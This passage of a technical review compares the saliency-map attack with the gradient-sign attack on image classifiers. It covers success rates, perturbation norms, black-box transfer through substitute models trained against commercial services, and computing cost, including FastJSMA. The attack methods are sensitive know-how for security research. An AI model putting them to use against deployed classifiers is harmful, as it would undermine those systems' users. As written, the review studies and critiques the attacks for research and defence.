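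Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening works less well because it removes information that the network needs to recognise any digit, including the target. It may also work less well because most of a digit image is already black, which leaves far fewer pixels to darken than to brighten. The average distortion is lower for darkening, but it leaves out the 35% of attempts that failed, which probably needed the most changes, so it doesn't show that darkening is more efficient.

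The success rate also depends on the particular network. Combey and colleagues trained a similar LeNet to 99.49% test accuracy and ran the original attack with the same limit on the images it classified correctly. The attack succeeded on 87.34% of them, about ten percentage points below the original 97%, and changed an average of 44.6 pixels. On a second LeNet with 98.94% test accuracy, the attack succeeded on 96.7% of the first 1,000 test images, close to the original result. They attribute the lower success rate on the first LeNet to its being a better network.

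### Which digits are hard to attack

The attack's success depended on both the original digit and the target digit. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were the hardest to turn into another digit, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were the easiest. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy.

This is probably partly because the attack can only add white. A 1 or a 7 has few strokes, so an attacker can add strokes to turn it into another digit, but can't erase the loops of an 8 to make a 1. Papernot and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how the class probabilities changed during the attacks. In the hard cases, most of the extra pixels were needed to make the network stop predicting the original class. After that, reaching the target took about the same number of pixels as in the easy cases. They also found that the network's confidence was higher for some original classes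 than for others.

Success rate and distortion each give only part of the picture, so they combined them into a measure called hardness. For each pair of a source digit s and a target digit t, they ran the attack with nine distortion limits from 0.3% to 38.3%. Each limit gives a success rate τ and an average distortion ε, and the hardness is the area under the curve of ε against τ:

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

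In a made-up example, three limits give success rates of 20%, 60% and 100%, with average distortions of 1%, 2% and 3%. The area under the curve of distortion against success rate, added up between neighbouring points, is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.6. A pair of digits that needs more distortion for the same success rates gets a higher value.

However, the formula can give a lower hardness when the attack succeeds less often. If the success rate in this example stayed at 60% at the third limit, the second term would vanish and the hardness would fall to 0.6. Hardness is therefore a fair comparison only between pairs that reach similar success rates. This may not have mattered much in the original experiment, where the highest limit allowed about 300 pixels.

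Hardness can only be calculated after running thousands of attacks, which is of little help to someone who wants to know whether a particular image is vulnerable. Papernot and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, adversarial distance, which needs only the first saliency map:

A(x, t) = 1 − (number of pixels with a saliency above 0) / (total number of pixels)

A distance close to 1 means that almost no pixels would push the image towards the target. In practice they counted pairs of pixels, as the attack does. They averaged the distance over 1,000 images for each combination of source and target digit and found a pattern similar to the one for hardness, though they compared the two only as shaded grids. The measure ignores how much each useful pixel helps, which could matter because a typical attack needs only about 32 of them. They also suggested using the smallest distance over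 many images and targets to score a whole network's robustness.

Papernot and colleagues saw these measures as groundwork for defences, and they also briefly tried adversarial training. They added 18,000 altered digits to the training set, trained a new network and attacked it. The success rate fell by 7.2% and the average distortion rose by 37.5%. Combey and colleagues found a similar effect when they added 20,000 digits altered by the original attack. Success fell from 87.34% to 77.94%, and the average number of pixels changed rose from 44.6 to 54.5. These gains in robustness are much smaller than those Goodfellow and colleagues reported for the gradient-sign attack, perhaps because these experiments added a fixed set of examples only once.

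### Attacks without a chosen target

Wiyatno and Xu's untargeted version selects pixels whose change lowers the probability of the correct class and raises the others. It only has to swap the original attack's two saliency maps, applying the darkening rule to the correct class to find pixels to brighten and the brightening rule to find pixels to darken. It stops as soon as the network assigns the image to any wrong class.

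Their maximal version also removes the need to choose between brightening and darkening pixels. In each round it scores every pair of pixels for every class, considering both making a wrong class more likely and making the correct one less likely. It then makes the highest-scoring change and records it, so that it doesn't switch the same pixel back and forth.

Wiyatno and colleagues report these averages for MNIST, where every version succeeded on all the images:

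| Version | Pixels changed | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, brightening | 34.8 | 4.32 |
| Targeted, darkening | 32.1 | 3.88 |
| Untargeted, brightening | 17.6 | 3.35 |
| Untargeted, darkening | 19.7 | 3.44 |
| Maximal | 14.9 | 3.04 |

Darkening succeeded every time in Wiyatno and Xu's experiment, compared with 64.7% of the time in the original. They set no limit on the number of rounds and counted only the easiest target for each image, which makes success much more likely.

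The table and Wiyatno and Xu's earlier paper differ on how untargeted attacks compare with the easiest targeted one. In the table, untargeted attacks seem to need about half as many pixels. In the earlier paper, they took one or two more rounds. In one set of results there for an undefended network, the brightening attacks changed 17.9 pixels with the easiest target and 18.8 with no target. The figures for the maximal version on MNIST are the same in both publications, so the difference is in the targeted figures. The later targeted figure of 34.8 pixels is close to the 32 that Papernot and colleagues found across all nine targets, so it may be an average over targets rather than a result for the easiest one. If so, most of the saving comes from letting the attack take the easiest wrong class, and the maximal version adds a modest improvement by searching in both directions.

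### Weighting the classes by probability

Carlini and Wagner pointed out in 2016 that the original saliency map treats all classes other than the target equally, even those the network has already ruled out. If a class has a raw score of −40, raising it to −20 makes no practical difference, because the softmax still gives it a probability of almost zero. The saliency map still counts the rise of 20 against the pixel, so the attack may reject a pixel that would have helped the target class.

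Defensive distillation makes the flaw worse because it inflates the raw scores. In Carlini and Wagner's experiment, the sum of their absolute values rose from an average of 5.8 to 482, and the original attack succeeded only 0.45% of the time on a distilled network. To undo the inflation, Carlini and Wagner divided the raw scores by a constant, then applied the softmax and took the derivatives of the result. This raised the success rate to 96.4%, with an average of 36.4 pixels changed. Wiyatno and Xu succeeded with unmodified raw scores on a distilled network, which seems to conflict with Carlini and Wagner's account, though Wiyatno and Xu counted only the easiest targets.

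Combey and colleagues proposed a more general correction that multiplies each class's derivative by its current probability. They derived it from the logarithm of the target's probability, which changes with pixel i at the rate

∂ log pₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − pₜ)·∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σₖ≠ₜ pₖ·∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

The weighted map replaces bᵢ with Σₖ≠ₜ pₖ·∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ, where pₖ is the softmax probability of class k, and otherwise works like the original. A class with a probability of zero adds nothing to the sum. The weighted map avoids the vanishing derivatives that made Papernot and colleagues prefer raw scores, because the logarithm cancels the tiny factor that causes them.

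Combey and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that assigns probabilities of 0.5 to class 1, 0.49 to class 2, 0.01 to class 3 and zero to every other class. The attacker wants the network to choose class 2. The table uses invented derivatives to show how the two maps would treat two pixels that affect only classes 1 and 2.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative for class 2 (the target) | 1 | 1 |
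| Derivative for class 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Derivative for class 4 | 3 | −5 |
| Original map | Rejected (others' total is +1) | Accepted, score 2 |
| Weighted map | Accepted, score 1 | Rejected (weighted total is +1.5) |
| Rate of change of log p for the target | +1.51 | −0.99 |

The original map gets both pixels wrong. It rejects pixel A because of a rise in class 4, which the classifier has no chance of predicting, and it accepts pixel B even though brightening it would make the target less likely. Any pixel that the weighted conditions accept raises the target's probability, at least for a small change.

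Another version, the Taylor map, also multiplies each pixel's derivatives by 1 − xᵢ, which is how much brighter the pixel can still get. A pixel at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, but changing it counts as much toward the distortion limit as changing a black pixel.

Combey and colleagues compared the three maps on every correctly classified test image, targeting each of the nine wrong classes and allowing at most 56 rounds.

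| Map | MNIST success | MNIST pixels | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.34% | 44.6 | 84.91% | 46.1 |
| Weighted | 96.98% | 38.1 | 94.99% | 38.8 |
| Taylor | 98.68% | 35.5 | 96.96% | 37.5 |

The averages cover only successful attempts, so they probably understate the improvement. The new maps succeeded on many images on which the original failed, and those images are likely to need more changes than most.

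The same weighting improved the untargeted attack on 1,000 images of traffic signs from 43 classes, raising the success rate from 91.35% to 95.31% and lowering the average number of changed features from 20.7 to 17.6. The untargeted Taylor version reached a success rate of 96.87% with an average of 15.9 changed features.

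## Both attacks compared at the same perturbation size

Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel of a digit by 0.25, while the saliency-map attack typically turns about 32 pixels white. Which perturbation is smaller depends on the measure, as with the four-pixel image, and on how many of the gradient-sign changes clipping cancels. The table therefore shows the gradient-sign attack twice, once with every pixel changing and once with clipping cancelling half of the changes. The saliency-map figures are based on the assumption that the attack picks pixels that start out black.

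| Measure | 784 pixels by 0.25 | 392 pixels by 0.25 | 32 pixels from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 784 | 392 | 32 |
| L1 | 196 | 98 | 32 |
| L2 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| L∞ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The saliency-map attack makes the smaller perturbation by L0 and L1 and the larger one by L∞. Clipping reverses the L2 ranking. The middle column is closer to results on real digits, where Xu and colleagues found that the gradient-sign attack altered 56% of the pixels. Altering that share of pixels gives an L2 of about 5.2, which is still less than the saliency-map attack's 5.7.

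Suppose the gradient-sign attack changes m pixels by ε and the saliency-map attack changes k pixels by 1. Their L1 sizes, εm and k, are equal when k = εm. Their L2 sizes, ε√m and √k, are equal when k = ε²m. With ε = 0.25 and m = 392, the L2 sizes are equal when k is about 25, and the L1 sizes when k is 98. A saliency-map attack that changes between 25 and 98 pixels is therefore smaller than the gradient-sign attack by L1 but larger by L2. Most reported averages for the targeted attack on digits fall in this range.

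The measures can disagree even more on larger images. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses two standard inequalities to extend results from one measure to another. For a perturbation δ of n features,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n·‖δ‖∞ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n·‖δ‖₂

where the subscripts give the measure. An unclipped gradient-sign perturbation reaches the upper limit of both inequalities because all its changes are equal. On a digit, √n is 28, and indeed 7.0 is 28 times 0.25 and 196 is 28 times 7.0. A perturbation of a single pixel reaches the lower limits, where L1, L2 and L∞ are all the same. The gap between the limits grows from a factor of 28 on a digit to 55 on a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 on an ImageNet photograph.

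The size of the jumps matters too. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024), in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, list measurements of a few altered CIFAR-10 images. In one example of each attack, both successful, the saliency-map attack is smaller by L2 as well as L1:

| Measure | Gradient-sign attack | Saliency-map attack |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| L1 | 91.9 | 3.0 |
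| L2 | 1.66 | 0.43 |
| L∞ | 0.03 | 0.18 |

No feature changed by more than 0.18 in the saliency-map example, so the attack probably used small jumps. The L0 figures are odd because they imply that this attack changed every feature. L1 squared divided by L2 squared is a better guide, since very small changes barely affect it. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) calls this ratio effective support. It equals the number of changed features when all the changes are the same size. Here it is about 49 for the saliency-map attack and nearly 3,072 for the gradient-sign attack, so the L0 count probably included tiny rounding differences.

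### Attacking a hidden model through a substitute

The 2016 paper on black-box attacks directly compares the two attacks in experiments. Papernot and colleagues built their substitutes for digit classifiers in rounds. The attacker starts with 100 to 150 images, gets their labels from the hidden model and trains a rough substitute network on them. The attacker then copies each image and shifts every pixel of the copy by 0.1, in the direction that raises the substitute's score for that image's label. The hidden model labels the new images, and the attacker retrains the substitute. Each round doubles the collection, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400.

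In their main experiments, Papernot and colleagues ran only the gradient-sign attack on the substitutes, with ε = 0.3, and measured how often the resulting examples also fooled the hidden models. MetaMind, Amazon and Google hosted three of the hidden models on commercial services that trained classifiers on uploaded data.

| Hidden model | Substitute | Transferability |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, digits | Network, starting from MNIST digits | 84.24% |
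| MetaMind, digits | Network, starting from digits drawn on a trackpad | 78.72% |
| Amazon, digits | Logistic regression | 96.19% |
| Google, digits | Logistic regression | 88.94% |
| Locally trained network, traffic signs | Three networks | 64.24% to 69.03% |

These rates include images that the hidden model would have misread without an attack, about 5% of digits for MetaMind and 8% for Amazon and Google. The ε for the traffic-sign result is on a different scale from the others because Papernot and colleagues divided those images by their standard deviation before applying it.

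To choose between the two attacks, they trained another digit network as the hidden model and built nine substitutes with different architectures. At ε = 0.4, the gradient-sign attack's transferability ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% and averaged about 60%. The highest figure came from a substitute with the same architecture as the hidden model, and the largest drop came from removing all the convolutional layers. They advised against steps above 0.4, which added little transferability and made the changes easier for people to see.

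The saliency-map attack with full jumps had an average transferability of 14.70% at 7.14% distortion (56 pixels) and 55.53% at 28.57% distortion (224 pixels).

### Matching the attacks by L1

To compare the attacks fairly, Papernot and colleagues matched them by L1, which they calculated as

‖δ‖₁ = ε·‖δ‖₀

Here ‖δ‖₀ is the share of features changed and ε is the change to each, so their product is the average change per feature. The gradient-sign attack counts as changing 100% of the features, so changing every pixel by 0.4 gives the same perturbation size as changing 40% of the pixels by 1. The paper called the attacks comparable at this size, with each doing better on some of the substitutes. It concluded that the choice depends on which kind of change is more acceptable: "all features perturbed a little vs. few features perturbed a lot".

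On a digit, both perturbations have an L1 norm of about 314, but the L2 norm is 11.2 for the gradient-sign attack and 17.7 for the saliency-map attack. To match the gradient-sign attack's L2 norm, the saliency-map attack could change only 16% of the pixels, or about 125. Its transferability rises with distortion, so changing 16% of the pixels would give a transferability between the reported 14.70% and 55.53%, below the gradient-sign attack's average of 60%. The finding that the attacks are comparable therefore depends on matching them by L1 norm.

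The rule also does not account for clipping. If clipping cancels half of the changes, a step of 0.4 has a true L1 of 157 and should be compared with a saliency-map attack that changes 20% of the pixels. The gradient-sign attack again does better in that comparison.

The comparison also depends on the step size, ε. On the substitute that copied the hidden model's architecture, the gradient-sign attack's transferability was 22.35% at ε = 0.25, 75.74% at 0.4 and 85.22% at 0.5. The saliency-map attack averaged 55.53% at a distortion of 28.57%, so it may have had an advantage at smaller sizes, at least before allowing for clipping. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that an attack can do well at one size limit and badly at another.

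Even within the saliency-map attack, L1 doesn't determine transferability. When Papernot and colleagues still changed 39.80% of the pixels but reduced the change to each from 1 to 0.7, transferability fell by roughly half, to about 50% at most. Changing 28.57% of the pixels by the full 1 gives almost the same L1, and transferability was 55.53%, so concentrating the change on fewer pixels seems to have worked better.

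### The evidence behind the trade-off claim

This experiment provides little information about the saliency-map attack as people normally use it. The original version stops as soon as the network outputs the target class, usually after changing about 4% of the pixels. Papernot and colleagues made it continue until it had changed a fixed number of pixels, because further changes make the substitute more confident in its wrong answer and make the hidden model more likely to give the same answer. The matched size of 40% is ten times the usual distortion and far above the 14.29% that the 2015 paper gave as the limit for people to recognise the digits.

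At its usual size, the saliency-map attack probably transfers poorly. Even with 56 changed pixels, its average transferability was only 14.70%, and that includes any digits the hidden model would have misclassified without an attack. The small perturbations reported in 2015 are therefore mainly useful to an attacker who can see inside the model. An attacker who relies on a substitute model has to use considerably larger ones.

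The paper also didn't measure how often people or software detected either attack, or how long either took to run. Its two sentences on the trade-off come at the end of the algorithm descriptions, before the experiments. They were a judgement based on how the attacks work and on earlier results, and the later comparison didn't test them. "Reduces perturbations" was a reasonable description for L0 and L1 in the white-box setting, but it wasn't a finding about detection. If anything, the L1-matched results suggest that neither attack has a clear advantage.

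### Newer ways to compare attacks

McDaniel, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later returned to the problem of comparison with Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues. Their paper, *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, describes existing attacks as having "incomparable definitions of optimality". Changing the fewest pixels is a different problem from doing the most damage within an L∞ limit.

The largest recent benchmark avoids the issue by ranking attacks only against others that limit the same measure. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they recorded the smallest perturbation with which each attack succeeded. They then plotted the network's accuracy against the size limit, so a better attack has a smaller area under its curve. As a reference they used an ideal attack, made up of the best result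 that any attack achieved on each image. An attack's score, called optimality, is

(R − A) / (R − A*)

where A is the area for the attack, A* is the area for the ideal attack, and R is the network's normal accuracy multiplied by the size at which the ideal attack fools it on every image. In a made-up example, a network has 90% accuracy and the ideal attack reduces it to zero at a size of 10, so R is 9. If the ideal attack has an area of 3 and the tested attack has an area of 5, the score is 4/6, or 67%.

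Cinà and colleagues improved the gradient-sign attack by adding a search over step sizes, but it still scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10 by L∞, compared with 94.6% for the basic iterative method and 97.6% for the best attack. Single-step versions for L2 and L1 scored 37.9% and 28%. The gradient-sign attack's perturbations are therefore far from the smallest possible, even by L∞, the measure it limits.

There is no matching score for the saliency-map attack. Cinà and colleagues list it among the attacks that limit L0 but do not include it in their L0 results. The best L0 attack on CIFAR-10, σ-zero, scored 98.4%. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* instead names Sparse-PGD as the strongest white-box attack when the number of pixels is fixed. A score for the saliency-map attack would show how close it comes to these newer methods, but not whether it is better than the gradient-sign attack,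 because attacks are scored against a different ideal attack for each measure.

The benchmark also shows that the same attack can score differently in different software, which is a reason to be careful when comparing results. The APGD attack had an L1 score of about 91% in its original version but 26% in another library, which restarted it five times and so used up the computation limit. The gradient-sign attack is simple enough that five libraries gave it similar L∞ scores.

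Researchers comparing different kinds of perturbation now match them more carefully. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) uses the same average L1 per feature as Papernot and colleagues, but also gives each attack the same images, the same limits on individual features and, where possible, the same starting perturbation. Shirian and colleagues match the L1 that an attack actually uses on each image, which removes the problem of clipping. They first ran L1 attacks with a cap on the change to any one feature. For each successful attack, they measured the total change and used it as the limit for the uncapped attack on the same image.

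On ImageNet, adding the cap to one of these attacks reduced the median largest change from 0.457 to 0.016 and raised the median effective support from 215 to 1,770 features. The uncapped attack succeeded on 97% of the images on which the capped attack had succeeded. The two kinds of perturbation were similar in L1 size and in effect, but were spread very differently across features. The similarity in effect was less consistent on networks trained to resist attacks, some of which withstood the capped attack much better than the uncapped one.

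These experiments also show how much smaller the perturbations in both early attacks could be. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the uncapped attack succeeded on 96% of the images with an L1 limit of 4. A gradient-sign step of 8/255 on every feature has an L1 size of about 96. In experiments by Combey and colleagues, the saliency-map attack changed 46 features on average, so its L1 size could be as high as 46.

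Another option is to match attacks by their effect and then compare their sizes. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested a range of size measures from L1 to L2 and set each size limit so that the network's accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. Researchers usually associate L1 with concentrated changes, but by two standard measures of concentration, the perturbations were most concentrated at a point between L1 and L2. This was partly because the L1 attack used a different algorithm. Knowing which size measure an attack limits is therefore not enough to predict what its perturbations look like.

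The 2016 transferability figures allow a rough comparison of this kind for the gradient-sign and saliency-map attacks. At ε = 0.4 and at a distortion of 28.57%, they fooled the hidden digit network at similar average rates:

| | Gradient-sign, no clipping | Gradient-sign, half clipped | Saliency-map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average transferability | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| L0 | 784 | 392 | 224 |
| L1 | 314 | 157 | 224 |
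| L2 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 15.0 |
| L∞ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

For about the same effect on a hidden model, the saliency-map attack changes fewer pixels than the gradient-sign attack, but its perturbation is larger in L2 and L∞. Which perturbation is larger in L1 depends on how many of the gradient-sign changes remain after clipping, a number Papernot and colleagues did not report.

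## Computing cost and the attempts to speed up saliency maps

The saliency-map attack takes more computing than the gradient-sign attack, typically by a factor of several hundred. Much of that gap depends on the implementation, however, and newer few-pixel attacks avoid the step that makes the saliency-map attack impractical on photographs.

### Counting the operations

A forward pass through a network computes its class scores, and a backward pass computes the derivatives of one number, such as the loss or a single class score. The gradient-sign attack takes one of each, plus one small addition per feature. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so by its count the attack takes as much computation as three forward passes.

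The saliency-map attack usually changes about 32 pixels of a digit, which takes 16 rounds. Each round needs the derivatives of ten class scores, so the attack takes 160 backward passes and about 17 forward passes. That comes to 337 units of computation, 112 times as much as the gradient-sign attack. Papernot and colleagues describe calculating the derivatives forward, from the pixels to the scores. Working backwards takes less computation for digits because it needs one pass per class, and there are far fewer classes than pixels.

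The attack must then score pairs of pixels and choose one. A digit image has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs, so 16 rounds require up to 4.9 million scores, or 4.7 million if the program drops the pixels it has already changed. Each score takes only a few additions and a multiplication, so the scoring takes little computation at this size. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Doubling an image's width and height gives four times as many features and 16 times as many pairs.

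| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Backward passes per round | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Memory for the derivatives | 31 KB | 123 KB | 602 MB |
| Pairs to score in the first round | 306,936 | 4.7 million | 11.3 billion |
| Memory for the pair scores | 1.2 MB | 19 MB | 45 GB |

The memory figures assume four bytes per number. When Xu and colleagues tried the attack on ImageNet, their 64 GiB machine ran out of memory. The 45 GB of scores would have fitted, but a program that also stores the two sums behind each score needs about 136 GB.

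### Which shortcuts remove which cost

The attack uses only the target class's derivatives and the sum of the other classes' derivatives. Because a sum of derivatives equals the derivative of the sum, a program can add up the other classes' raw scores and run one backward pass on the total. With another pass for the target, each round takes two backward passes, however many classes there are, and produces exactly the same saliency map. For a digit, with ten classes, the total falls from 160 backward passes to 32, and on ImageNet each round needs two instead of 1,000. The same shortcut works for the weighted map if the program treats the class probabilities as fixed multipliers.

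None of this reduces the number of pairs. The simplest way to save memory is to score the pairs in blocks and keep only the best one so far. That removes the 45 GB table, but each round still takes 11.3 billion calculations.

A program can also find the best pair without scoring every pair. Suppose pixel A raises the target's score more than pixel B does, and also lowers the other classes' total more. In any pair that contains B but not A, replacing B with A gives the pair a better score, so the search can skip B except as a partner for A. If the program sorts the pixels by one of the two derivatives, it can quickly find those that no other pixel beats on both, and there are often few of them.

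A more drastic option is to choose single pixels instead of pairs, which worked equally well for Carlini and Wagner. That leaves only 150,528 candidates in a photograph.

In *ADVERSARIAL-PLAYGROUND*, Norton and Qi (2017) sped up the saliency-map attack because it was too slow for a website they were building, where visitors could generate adversarial digits on demand. Their version ranks the pixels by the target's derivative and requires one member of each pair to come from the top k. The number of pairs then grows with M·k instead of M², where M is the number of features. With k at 15% of the pixels, the attack scores about 92,000 pairs on a digit instead of 306,936.

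They tested it on the 10,000 MNIST test images with several limits on distortion. These are the results for a limit of 15%:

| Version | Success rate | Seconds per adversarial digit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4% | 0.745 |
| Top 10% of pixels | 77.7% | 0.468 |
| Top 15% | 81.6% | 0.473 |
| Top 20% | 83.3% | 0.466 |
| Top 30% | 84.4% | 0.464 |

Norton and Qi describe their version as twice as fast, but across all the limits the speed-up was between 1.5 and 1.7 times. It's also doubtful that the shortcut caused most of the speed-up. Expanding the search from the top 10% to the top 30% triples the number of combinations, yet the running time stayed the same, so scoring pairs can't have taken up much of that time. They compared their own program with the one in the CleverHans library and suggest that differences between the two explain why theirs sometimes succeeded more often. Those differences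 may also explain much of the speed-up. The shortcut should matter more on larger images, which they did not test.

### Measured times

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues generated each adversarial digit in less than a second on a machine with a Xeon E5-2680 v3 processor and an Nvidia K5200 graphics card. The slowest step was the matrix work that turns the derivatives into a saliency map, and they expected that using the graphics card better would speed it up.

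Xu and colleagues timed both attacks on one machine with a GTX 1080 graphics card, using the first 100 correctly classified images from each collection. The ranges for the targeted attacks cover two choices of target: the next class in numerical order and the least likely class.

| Seconds per image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign, one step | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
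| Gradient-sign, repeated steps | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Saliency-map | 0.8–1.0 | 8.4–13.6 | Out of memory |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 69–75 | 367–426 | 608–979 |

The saliency-map attack took 400 to 500 times as long as the gradient-sign attack on digits, and 420 to 680 times as long on CIFAR-10. On digits it changed 37 to 42 pixels on average, which took roughly 20 rounds. By the unit count above, the passes through the network alone would make it 130 to 150 times slower. The rest of the gap must come from scoring pairs and from the overhead of many small sequential steps.

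The difference in speed matters little to an attacker with one image, who can easily wait a second. But making an adversarial version of each of the 60,000 MNIST training digits would take about two minutes with the gradient-sign attack and more than 13 hours with the saliency-map attack, and adversarial training repeats this on every pass through the data. The saliency-map attack is still fast for an L0 attack, since Carlini and Wagner's took 30 to 90 times longer.

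Combey and colleagues timed the original map and their two improved ones on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, using a Tesla P100 graphics card. The original took 3,964 seconds, the weighted map 3,092 and the Taylor map 2,797. These times include attacks on each image toward all nine wrong classes, so the original took about 0.44 seconds per attempt. The new maps add almost no computation to each round, and their attacks finished sooner because they needed fewer rounds.

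These times are for images attacked one by one. When the same machine processed 1,000 images at once, all three versions took about 250 seconds, or less than 0.03 seconds per attempt. Batching made the original 16 times faster, a far larger gain than the better maps gave. It also removed the better maps' speed advantage, because a batch runs until its slowest image is finished.

On traffic signs, the untargeted versions differed much more in running time. The original took 3,604 seconds for 1,000 images and the Taylor version took 660, which is more than five times faster. Fewer rounds can't explain all of the speed-up. If every failed attempt ran to the limit of 56 rounds, the average fell only from about 14 rounds to nine, which would make the attack about 1.5 times faster. Some of the difference probably comes from how the two versions were programmed.

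The maximal version took the longest of the saliency-map attacks, at 7,470 seconds, even though it changed slightly fewer features than the original untargeted attack. It has to score each pair for all 43 classes in both directions. Wiyatno and Xu measured speed by the number of changed features, which doesn't account for this extra work.

Combey and colleagues also checked what benefit the extra computing time brings an attacker. They ran the untargeted Taylor version with no limit on the number of changed features, and the gradient-sign attack at the best-performing of several step sizes.

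| | MNIST, Taylor | MNIST, gradient-sign | CIFAR-10, Taylor | CIFAR-10, gradient-sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 93.2% | 100% | 88.2% |
| L1 | 13.6 | 227.2 | 13.3 | 150.9 |
| L2 | 3.49 | 12.80 | 2.93 | 2.74 |

They conclude that their attack is better by both L1 and L2, but on CIFAR-10 the gradient-sign perturbation is slightly smaller by L2. The result for digits depends on a step size of 0.75, three times the one that Goodfellow and colleagues used. The large reduction in L1 is more convincing because it appears on both datasets.

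### FastJSMA: two gradients instead of the full matrix

In 2025, Gao, Xu and colleagues, in *FastJSMA*, removed both the class-by-class derivatives and the pair search. Their attack is untargeted. It starts from the network's current output f(x), a list of N class probabilities, and makes two altered copies of the list to use as artificial labels:

- The suppression label lowers the current class by 1 and can also raise one candidate class by √N.
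- The excitation label lowers the current class by 1 and raises every other class by 1.

The attack computes a loss between the output and each label, then takes the gradient of each loss with respect to the pixels. Gao and colleagues do not say which loss they use. If it were squared error, the excitation gradient would be proportional to the current class's derivative minus the sum of the other classes' derivatives, so a single backward pass would combine the two quantities that the original saliency map keeps separate.

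The attack then divides each gradient by its average absolute value and adds the two:

G = N·g⁻ / mean|g⁻| + g⁺ / mean|g⁺|

Here g⁻ is the suppression gradient and g⁺ is the excitation gradient. Each feature gets one value in G, so the attack can rank features individually rather than in pairs, discard those with weak values and change the highest-ranked ones.

A step called class probing chooses the candidate class. The attack tries several of the most likely wrong classes in turn and stops at the first one that leads to a misclassification. If they all fail, it runs once more without a candidate. The number of classes to try is meant to be √N, where N is the number of classes in the dataset. This gives 10 for CIFAR-100 and 32 for ImageNet, but the CIFAR-10 experiments used 10 instead of 3.

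Gao and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18 networks with an RTX 3090 graphics card. The attack could change 8 pixels of a CIFAR image and 196 of an ImageNet photograph. They report both as about 0.78% of the image's pixels, but 196 of 50,176 pixels is 0.39%. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes and images of the same size.

| Images | Attack | Success rate | Microseconds per image | L2 |
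|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original, untargeted | 43.79% | 11,769 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weighted | 51.56% | 8,641 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | FastJSMA | 45.30% | 751 | 1.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | Original, untargeted | 43.87% | 61,166 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | Weighted | 49.78% | 51,065 | 1.24 |
| ImageNet | FastJSMA | 54.89% | 7,908 | 9.19 |

FastJSMA matched the success rate of the original JSMA and was 35 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 81 times faster on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the other two attacks ran out of memory, so FastJSMA was compared only with changing random pixels, which succeeded 2.97% of the time.

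Even the original attack took only about 0.012 seconds per CIFAR-10 image here, compared with 8.4 seconds or more in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The eight-pixel limit allowed only four rounds, the graphics card was newer, and the images probably ran in large batches. These differences in set-up reduced the running time more than FastJSMA did.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of pairs, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much of the original attack's running time depends on the number of classes. A straight line through the two running times gives a fixed time of about 6,300 microseconds plus 550 per class. By this estimate, the part that depends on the number of classes is about half of the running time on CIFAR-10 and 90% on CIFAR-100. Two exact backward passes per round would remove most of that growth without changing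 the saliency map, so they would have been a useful baseline.

The FastJSMA formula is an approximation of the original, although Gao and colleagues call the two mathematically equivalent. The original multiplies two rates and rejects any pair that has the wrong sign on either. FastJSMA adds two gradients instead, so a strong value in one can outweigh a wrong sign in the other. With ten classes, the suppression gradient also counts ten times as much. Both gradients contribute to the attack, as success on CIFAR-10 fell to 35.75% with the suppression gradient alone and 30.66% with the excitation gradient alone.

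FastJSMA also seems to omit most of the original attack's step-by-step correction. Raising the number of changed pixels from 2 to 50 increased the success rate from 26.0% to 69.5%, but the running time stayed between about 320 and 410 microseconds. Recomputing the gradients after each pixel would have taken roughly 25 times as long for 50 pixels as for 2. The attack probably ranks the pixels once for each candidate class and then changes many of them, much as the gradient-sign attack relies on a single gradient.

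Weighted saliency maps succeeded more often than FastJSMA on both CIFAR datasets, with smaller L2 perturbations. The experiments do not include targeted attacks, a detector or the gradient-sign attack, so they don't establish how much slower saliency-map attacks still are than the gradient-sign attack. However, an attack that needs at least two gradients must take more computation than one that needs a single gradient.

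### Current few-pixel attacks

Newer attacks that change few features mostly drop the saliency map altogether. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, start with every feature free to change and use gradient descent to reduce the number that do. An exact count of changed features is no use for this, because it jumps from 0 to 1 and has no helpful gradient. They replace it with a smooth approximation:

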